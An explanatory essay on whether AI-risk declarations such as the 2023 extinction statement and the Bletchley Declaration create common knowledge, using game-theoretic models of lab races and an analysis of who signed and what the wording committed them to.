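# Joint Declarations and Consensus Reports as Attempts to Make AI Risk Common Knowledge

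## What common knowledge is and why people wanted it for AI danger

In philosophy and game theory, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Since 2023, scientists, company leaders and governments have put their names to public documents warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. One hope behind these documents was to turn a worry that many people held separately into common knowledge, on the theory that people act together more easily once they know others share their worry.

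The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its organisers wrote that one of their aims was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously.

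In November 2023, 28 countries (including China and the United States) and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. The governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the same summit, with a first edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sets out what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks but does not recommend any policy.

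The extinction statement and the Bletchley text are joint declarations, short texts without legal force that several parties sign to state a shared view or aim. The International AI Safety Report is a consensus report, a long expert assessment of what the evidence shows and where experts disagree.

### From private to common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) begins with a class waiting for its instructor, Peter. Suppose each student has heard separately that he will be late. Each has private knowledge, because she knows this but does not know whether anyone else does. The class has mutual knowledge, because everyone in it knows, although each student may think she is the only one. Then somebody says out loud that Peter told him he will be late again. All the students hear the remark and see the others hear it, so none can still think that she alone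 knows. They learn nothing new about Peter, but the remark changes their second-order beliefs, which are their beliefs about what other people believe.

Let K(E) mean "everyone in the group knows E". E is mutual knowledge if K(E) is true, and common knowledge if K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on are all true. Before the remark, E was mutual knowledge in the classroom but not common knowledge, because K(K(E)) was false.

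David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann defined it for two people: both know the event, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. He used this definition to prove a theorem about disagreement that is relevant to AI risk.

The solution to an old puzzle depends on the later steps in the series, even though they can seem to matter only to logicians. Some friends have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them, Ann and Ben, have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until whoever is messy has wiped. Everyone already knew that at least one face was messy, because Ann could see Ben, Ben could see Ann, and the rest could see both. But Ann could not tell whether Ben knew it, because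 if her own face was clean, Ben could not see a messy one.

After the announcement, Ann can work out that her own face is messy. If Ben had seen only clean faces, he would have known at the first bell that his own was messy. He didn't reach for a napkin, so he must see a messy face, and it can only be Ann's. Ben reasons the same way about Ann, and at the second bell both reach for a napkin. With ten messy diners, it takes ten bells. Without the announcement, the reasoning can't start, even though the cook told them something they could all already see.

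On Lewis's account, people can have common knowledge without holding infinitely many beliefs. Common knowledge rests on a public event, its basis, and a few conditions are enough to generate the whole series. Everyone knows that the event happened; anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else knows it; and everyone can draw the same conclusion from the event and knows that the others reason the same way. A remark in a small classroom easily meets these conditions, but whether a document on a website does depends on who reads it and who knows that they did.

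Lewis later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate term, because what a group believes in this way may be false, and a public event can lead everyone to share a mistake. This matters for warnings about an uncertain danger, because a warning's success as publicity is no evidence that the danger exists.

### Why private conversations do not add up to a public statement

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe used the same idea to explain ceremonies, rallies and mass advertising. A public ritual carries a message from a central source to an audience. Chwe argued that it also lets audience members know what the others know, and that this second effect is often the one that matters.

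Chwe uses an example from the 1996 Republican primary in the United States to show the difference between receiving a message and knowing that others have received it too. A firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand voters in Iowa to attack a rival's tax plan, and Dole's spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe grants that the content may have been the same, but a voter who took a call had little idea whether anyone else had received one, while a voter who saw a commercial knew that other people were seeing it too. Chwe adds that this difference would remain even if the commercial had reached fewer people than the calls. Similarly, a thousand private conversations about the dangers of AI could leave every researcher aware of a few colleagues' views but unsure what anyone else thought.

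Governments can exploit the gap between many people knowing something and its being common knowledge. Anwar el-Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977 set off major riots. Since then, Chwe reports, Egyptian governments have tried gradually shrinking the loaf and quietly replacing some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. A buyer might notice that her loaf was smaller, but she could not tell how many others had noticed.

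People are sometimes wrong about one another's views, not just unsure of them. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their own area favoured it. Even if supporters were concentrated in some areas, at most 30 percent of white Americans could have lived where most white people favoured segregation, so at least 42 percent were wrong about their neighbours.

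A public statement can end pluralistic ignorance, because people who thought they were alone see the names of others who agree. A published survey might also correct each reader's belief, but she would not know whether anyone else had read it. She needs to know that if she will speak up or take a risk only when others do. Chwe limits the argument to cases in which each person wants to act if enough others do. If everyone would rather leave the burden to others, however many of them act, knowing what the others think is not enough.

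### How the idea reached AI policy

Four years before the extinction statement, three researchers then at OpenAI applied this thinking to competition between AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). In the race they describe, a company that spends less on safety can move faster, which puts its rivals further behind and gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. If all the companies do this, they end up in roughly the same positions but with riskier systems, and all of them would have preferred the safer outcome.

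Askell and her co-authors then asked what makes companies in this position more likely to cooperate. One factor is trust, meaning each company's confidence that the others will cooperate, and four more concern what each company stands to gain or lose. Common knowledge matters mainly because it affects trust. They argued that when several parties share a concern, common knowledge of that fact "can be critical for the initiation of cooperation", and that a mistaken belief that the others do not share it could itself do damage. They thought this risk especially important between countries with different languages and cultures. Their example of a useful public text was the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the principles in 2017, and their many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race.

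Askell and colleagues claimed only that common knowledge can be critical for *starting* cooperation, not that it is enough to sustain it. They reasoned from a simple model of two companies and offered no evidence that the Asilomar signatories had changed their conduct; they described commitments of that sort as still abstract. They listed three other strategies alongside spreading accurate beliefs: joint research, opening AI development to oversight, and rewards or penalties. On oversight, they noted that some parties to the debate on autonomous weapons had cited the difficulty of monitoring one another as a reason not to agree to strict rules. This suggests that a shared worry leads to little cooperation when nobody can check what the others are doing. Gillian Hadfield, the paper's third author, later signed the extinction statement.

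### What exactly becomes common knowledge

It is easy to say that a famous warning made "the danger of AI" common knowledge. That phrase runs together several propositions which need different support:

- Serious people are worried.
- The danger is real and of a certain size.
- Others will hold back if I do.

A list of signatures is good evidence that serious people are worried, because signing is a public expression of worry. Readers still have to assume that the signers meant it, since a company leader could sign out of conviction, for reputation, or both.

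Readers may also take the signers' opinion as evidence of how large the danger is, and Aumann's theorem shows how far this could go in an ideal case. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and the probabilities they later assign to an event are common knowledge between them, then those later probabilities are equal. Experts on AI risk who have made their estimates public and still disagree must therefore fail to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions. They may have started from different assumptions, may not reason as the theorem requires, or may not have common knowledge of one another's estimates. The extinction statement contains no probability, so its readers have no number to converge on.

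The claim that others will hold back if I do is about conduct, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two. If a fact is common knowledge, so is everything it implies; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof. But my rival's worry doesn't imply anything about whether it will train a larger model next month. A worried rival may still race because it expects me to race.

Which of these propositions a document could make common knowledge, and among whom, depends on a handful of plain questions.

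- What did its signers or authors assert? If they asserted only concern, then concern is the most that readers can learn directly from their names.
- Who stands behind it in public? Bengio and colleagues included a disclaimer that their text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the experts whom governments nominated gave technical feedback only. A reader cannot infer from the text what any one government believes.
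- Who is missing? An absent signature tells a competitor little, and it matters most when it belongs to the party whose restraint everyone else is waiting for.
- Who can everyone presume has seen it? This is Lewis's condition on a public basis, and a long technical report will meet it for a much smaller group than a sentence in the newspapers.
- Did anyone state what they would do, and under what conditions?

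### Restraint and safety procedures

An answer to the last of those questions can describe either a safety procedure or restraint. A safety procedure is testing, reporting, auditing or a written policy, and it need not delay or stop anything. Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing the development or release of AI when the actor could have gone ahead and would lose something by holding back. Askell and colleagues included both in their definition of responsible development, which covers testing a system for safety and being willing to postpone its release or abandon the project.

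That was reasonable for their purposes, but it is too generous for judging whether a warning led anyone to hold back, because a company can add procedures every year without slowing down. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. The same year, several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models might give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. The safeguards may well have reduced the danger, but adding them to a release is a safety procedure rather than restraint. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 comes closer to restraint, since the company cited safety and security concerns and released the model in stages instead of all at once.

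In 2018 OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This was an unusually explicit promise of restraint, but publishing it did not require OpenAI to give anything up at the time. Similarly, a framework that requires a company to halt development once a model crosses a danger threshold is a safety procedure, and it becomes restraint only when a model crosses the threshold and the company halts.

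## What game theory says a public warning can change

A company that believes AI is dangerous has to decide whether to slow down, and the right choice depends partly on what its rivals will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A small example with made-up payoffs shows when a public warning can change the company's choice.

### Two labs and one danger

Two labs each choose either to race, building more capable AI as fast as they can, or to hold back. If both make the same choice, they split a market worth 10 and each gets 5. If only one races, it takes the whole market and the other gets nothing. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each lab loses 20, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is p if both labs race and 0.8p if only one does, so each lab's expected loss is 20p or 16p.

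| A lab's payoff | Other lab holds | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds | 5 | −16p |
| It races | 10 − 16p | 5 − 20p |

Suppose p is 0.1. If one lab races alone, it gets 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 and the lab that holds gets −1.6. If both race, each gets 5 − 2 = 3, and if both hold, each gets 5. Each lab therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds (8.4 instead of 5) or races (3 instead of −1.6). Because both labs would still prefer 5 each to 3 each, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

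Common knowledge of the danger changes nothing here, because the argument for racing doesn't depend on what the other lab believes or does. This is still true at p = 0.3, where two racing labs each expect to lose 1, but a lone racer expects 10 − 4.8 = 5.2, slightly more than the 5 it would get if both held back.

The game changes once a lab gets no more from racing alone than from holding together. That happens when 10 − 16p = 5, so the threshold is p = 5/16, or 0.3125. At p = 0.4, a lone racer gets 3.6, the lab that held gets −6.4, and two racers get −3 each. A lab now prefers to hold if the other holds (5 against 3.6) and to race if the other races (−3 against −6.4). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Both labs holding and both labs racing are equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. A warning that raises both labs' estimates of p from 0.1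 to 0.4 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but the mutual race remains one too.

The threshold depends on the danger to a lab that races alone. If labs thought that only a two-sided race could end in catastrophe, a lone racer would get a payoff of 10 however high p was, and holding together would never be stable. A warning therefore has to persuade each lab that winning is dangerous too. A lab head who thinks their own lab is the careful one can accept every claim about AI in the warning and conclude that their lab should win the race.

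### How sure a lab has to be

Let q be the probability that a lab gives to the other lab's holding. At p = 0.4, its expected payoffs are:

- from holding, 5q − 6.4(1 − q) = 11.4q − 6.4
- from racing, 3.6q − 3(1 − q) = 6.6q − 3

Holding is better when 4.8q is more than 3.4, so the lab should hold only if it is at least 71% sure that the other lab will too. For any p above the threshold, it needs a confidence of at least (5 − 4p)/(12p).

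| Chance of catastrophe if both race (p) | Confidence needed to hold |
|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |

Just past the threshold, a lab needs near-certainty about its rival. As the danger grows, less trust will do.

Much of that confidence has to come from second-order beliefs, or what each lab thinks the other believes. Suppose Lab A puts p at 0.4 and Lab B puts it at 0.1. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects −3 from racing and −6.4 from holding back, so it races too. One lab with a low estimate of p is therefore enough to make both race.

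A may race even if B is worried, as long as A thinks B might not be. Suppose both labs put p at 0.4, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is unworried. A can then be at most 60% sure that B will hold, so it races. A public statement could help here by showing A that B shares its worry. But it would have to show that B is worried enough, because someone who puts p at 0.1 can sincerely sign a sentence calling the risk a global priority, and a lab led by that person is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

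Doubts also compound. If A is 80% sure that B is worried, and thinks a worried B has an 80% chance of holding, its confidence that B will hold is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is too low. Common knowledge that both labs put p at 0.4 would remove A's doubt about whether B is worried, but not necessarily its doubt about whether a worried B would hold.

### What promises add

The labs could tell each other that they will hold. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, because making it doesn't change the payoffs or bind anyone. Aumann argued in 1990 that in games like this one, the promise is weak evidence that a lab will hold. At p = 0.4, a lab that has secretly decided to race gets 3.6 if the other holds and −3 if the other races. It gains 6.6 if its promise persuades the other lab to hold instead of race, so it will promise to hold just as readily as an honest lab would.

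The promise can still help in the assurance game. A lab that expects its promise to be believed does best by keeping it, because it gets 5 for keeping it and 3.6 for breaking it. Talking can therefore help two labs settle on the better of two stable outcomes. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.1, because a lab whose promise is believed gets 8.4 by breaking it. Stronger evidence than a promise would be an act that a lab planning to race would avoid, such as giving up the chips it needs or letting outsiders inspect its training runs.

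### How close to common knowledge is close enough

The labs can fail to build trust however many times they confirm to each other that they both know about the danger. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how this can happen in a game where only one of the two players learns which situation they are in, and messages between them can get lost.

Applied to the labs, the danger is either low (p = 0.1) or high (p = 0.4), and only Lab A finds out which. If it is high, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email is lost, which happens to 1% of them. Before A finds out, the chances are 51% low and 49% high, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The argument then climbs one email at a time:

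- If the danger is low, A sends nothing and races.
- If B receives nothing, either the danger is low (51%) or it is high and the first email was lost (1% of 49%, or 0.49%). B is 99% sure that the danger is low and A is racing, so B races.
- If A has sent an email and hears nothing back, either its email was lost (1%) or B's confirmation was (1% of the other 99%, or 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so A is less than 50% sure that B even got the message. It needs to be 71% sure that B will hold, so it races.
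- If B has received one email and hears nothing after confirming it, B makes the same calculation about A, and races.

The same reasoning applies after ten emails or a thousand. Each lab may know that the danger is high, know that the other knows, and so on for a thousand levels, and still race. If the danger had been common knowledge, both labs could have held back.

The result requires that holding be the riskier choice. If the high danger were p = 0.6, a lab would need to be only 36% sure that the other would hold, so A's near-even odds would be enough and the labs could hold after a single email. The result also requires both labs to follow the chain of reasoning through every step, which people seldom do.

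Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave a more general reply in 1989, replacing knowledge with belief of a given strength. A fact is common 90% belief in a group if everyone is at least 90% sure of it, everyone is at least 90% sure that everyone is that sure, and so on. They showed that when the percentage is high enough given the stakes, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

Suppose instead that the labs learn that p is 0.4 from a television broadcast, and each lab that watches is 90% sure that the other watched too. If watchers hold, each watcher is at least 90% sure that the other lab will hold, which is more than the 71% it needs, so holding is stable. The emails fail because the sender of the last unanswered email is always only about 50% sure that it arrived, however many came before. A public warning therefore doesn't have to create perfect common knowledge to make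 holding stable.

### What the formal models of AI races add

In one early model of an AI race, a public warning would change nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing to a team that succeeds is as bad as disaster.

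In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But lowering s also adds risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five cuts that chance to 20%.

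Every team in this model already knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, and cuts them anyway. Information about capability makes disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 1/3 if each team knows only its own, and 5/12 if everyone knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

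Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, then by their formulas both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

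The two-lab example has no such top range, because joining a rival's race adds at most 4 to a lab's expected loss and brings a market gain of 5. If a catastrophe cost 40 instead of 20, a lab would do better to hold even if its rival raced, once p passed 0.625. Whether a warning could make restraint safe without trust therefore depends on how bad people think the catastrophe would be, as well as how likely they think it is.

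Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration as signs that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and conclude that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume. However, their model assigns both states the same level of harm, and they leave each state's beliefs about the other's beliefs to future work. The model supports the claim that a shared and sufficiently high estimate of that harm makes a pause possible, but it doesn't show whether public declarations produce such an estimate.

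*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) opens by quoting the extinction statement but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, the players are already racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe would harm both equally, so the harm cancels out when each player compares its options. A greater danger therefore deters neither player, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI at an expected loss.

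In the two-lab example, suppose Lab A is certain that B will race, and a single racer is as likely to cause the catastrophe as two. A then gets 5 − 20p by racing and −20p by holding, so racing is better by 5 whatever p is. If B might hold, A also has to compare 10 − 20p from racing with 5 from holding, so p affects its choice. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, which is reasonable late in a race but fixes the belief that a joint declaration is meant to change. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, modelled the earlier stage, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, and found that cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

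Labs can also watch each other and respond, which these one-off choices don't allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and pacing means going no faster than that knowledge allows. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria in a middle range, and only pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is high.

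At middling levels of risk, lack of trust is again the obstacle. In one worked example, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races for a gain of only 1.5%. Secrecy adds to the problem, because if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, pacing survives only when the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's progress was harmful, but the teams in their model chose once and could not react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can answer a burst of speed with one of their own, so learning of it in time helps keep both in check.

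### How much a higher believed danger changes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three labs to compare racing with a common rule. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. In the main case, racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

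The labs race because each one requires too large a safety gain before it will accept a month's delay. Acting together, they would accept the delay for a 0.25% cut in the cumulative hazard, which equals their monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the cut it requires to 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from its two rivals adds another 7.5 percentage points. Each lab therefore requires a cut of about 8.3%, 33 times what the group would accept.

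Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and the rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69. People who believe the higher chance of catastrophe have much more to gain from agreeing on a rule.

Gan adjusted the pull of the prize in each case so that racing labs would still spend half their computing power on research. The result therefore does not show labs slowing down because they believe the higher figure. If the prize and its pull stayed fixed, a greater danger would make each month of delay worth more and slow every lab somewhat. Even at 75%, though, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Unlike the labs in the two-lab example, which must either race or hold, Gan's labs can cheat slightly, and a little extra speed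 adds only a little danger. Gan's labs also set their speed once and, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, cannot punish a cheat.

One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three adopts the near-halt alone, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. Safety procedures without a limit on speed also do little. When Gan raised the share of computing power every lab devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raced harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%.

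All these figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed both the size of the prize and the racing speed. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A larger shared danger makes a binding rule more valuable, but it does not make a pledge self-enforcing.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

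The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the usual case for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the payoffs behind that argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.) They start from a standard prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. They then revise the game in three steps.

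They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing brings several separate catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close behind. They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5 because cooperation reduces the risks and brings benefits of its own. The result is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion while granting that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption itself implies a race is likely to end in great-power war, loss of control or damage to liberal democracy.

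If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, common knowledge can help more than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. But a general warning about racing most directly supports the first of their revisions, which leaves the dilemma intact. The game changes only when states also come to doubt the prize or to expect more from cooperation, and a government that still expects to dominate the world by winning has no reason to accept those revisions. Even in the final version of the game, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing. They answer that no state can be sure of this, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They therefore want agreements that states can verify and enforce, which would change the payoffs as well as the beliefs.

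A public warning can also backfire by making the prize look bigger. An announcement that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also implies that it may soon be powerful enough to defeat a rival. Suppose a warning raises both labs' estimates of p from 0.3 to 0.4, but also convinces them that racing alone would win 12 instead of 10. A lone racer then expects 12 − 6.4 = 5.6, which beats the 5 from holding, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for p has risen from 0.3125 to 0.4375. Gan's labs also respond to a bigger prize, raising research from 8% of their computing power to 50% and then 95% as the prize grows from a quarter of the industry's value to half and then three quarters. Roussel and colleagues found that greater certainty that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing. In their winner-takes-all case with equal states, halving the uncertainty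 roughly doubles how large the loss from a catastrophe must look before a mutual pause becomes stable, from about 0.8 to 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A warning could therefore do harm, but how much depends on whether its audience had already noticed the prize.

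## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, the heads of three companies racing to build the most capable AI signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The statement could show each company that its rivals were worried, which is the first thing a lab in an assurance game needs to know.

### The wording

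The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI. The statement was meant to make that easier and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who "also" took those risks seriously. The organisers wanted common knowledge of people's opinions, not of AI. The word "also" suggests that they were writing partly for readers who were already worried and thought few others were.

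Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that could unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. He also feared that people "might object to small details" in a longer text, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

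The statement commits a signatory to very little. It says the risk "should be a global priority", but not who should make it one or what they should give up. Even the strength of the demand is unclear. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) took a global priority to be one of humanity's most important and urgent problems. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed, thought he was asking the world to put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics, and in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* he called that "a really low bar".

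The sentence also gives no probability, date, cause or course of action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out most of these gaps on the day the statement was published, and an AI professor writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* complained that such vague wording was bound to cause alarm. The missing cause matters because signatories could have had different dangers in mind. Lazar and his co-authors thought that "risk of extinction from AI" implied an AI acting on its own. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories, had recently listed several routes to disaster, and the main one was a malicious person giving an AI harmful instructions.

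Headlines about the statement made more definite claims than its signatories had. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk in its headline as "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had compared priorities, not probabilities or death tolls. In their headlines, the *New York Times* wrote that AI "poses" a risk of extinction, and the BBC wrote that AI could lead to extinction.

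### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by its launch. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Other signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and professors at Chinese universities. People from outside the field also signed, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The Center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

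Meta's leaders did not sign, and the Center pointed this out in its press release. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. Elon Musk, who had signed a more demanding letter two months earlier, also did not sign.

The Center first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, before it reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. This order probably made signing easier, since anyone who joined after Hinton was unlikely to be seen as a lone eccentric. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This is close to a claim of pluralistic ignorance, but weaker, because Hendrycks said that *many* people were privately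 concerned, not that most were.

"Coming-out" is an exaggeration for the best-known company heads. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong". In March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had noted that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind acknowledged serious risks in public. The statement's contribution was to put all their names under the same words on the same day. Each could see that the others had signed, and knew that the others could see it too.

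### What became common knowledge

A signature on the statement doesn't show exactly what the signatory believed. Two days after the launch, Schneier, a security expert who had signed, wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and missed the importance of the word "extinction" in the 22-word statement. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. His mistake doesn't discredit the 350 other signatories, and most of the prominent ones had described their fears elsewhere.

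The names together are better evidence. They made it common knowledge that a substantial number of serious people, including the heads of three leading AI companies, were willing to describe extinction from AI as a risk that deserved the world's attention. This was almost fully common knowledge among those company heads and the researchers who followed the field, because the list was public, the press covered it in several countries, and anyone in the industry could assume that everyone else in it had heard. Many people in the wider public knew of the warning and could guess that others did, but fewer would have known who had signed it or what the text left out.

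The statement had weaker support among governments and Chinese AI companies, both of which matter in an AI race. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed, but the Center's published list of prominent signatories includes no head of a Chinese company building frontier AI. No government signed, though Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, signed as an individual.

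The statement gave readers much less reason to agree on the size of the danger. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, conflated the danger with concern about it when he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the statement showed "it is commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). He added that people working on the technology took the threats seriously. The list of signatories supports that remark, but his claim that the threats are real needs evidence about AI, and the statement contains none.

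The signatories didn't promise to do anything, so the statement couldn't show any company that its rivals would hold back. Hendrycks told ABC that all parties would need to recognise that an AI arms race would be dangerous. The statement doesn't mention a race, and a company head could sign it while planning to win one.

### Two letters that asked for more

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Asilomar principles, organised two public letters that made demands, one two months before the extinction statement and the other two years after it. Comparing them with the statement gives a rough test of what the Center gained by asking for so little.

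| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Company leaders who signed | Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque, Connor Leahy | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman, Emad Mostaque | Emad Mostaque, Peng Zhang |
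| Signatures | 31,810 | More than 350 at launch | 71,390 |

The signature counts measure different things, because the institute invited the general public to sign and the Center sought out experts and public figures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. It also quoted OpenAI's earlier suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and said that point was "now".

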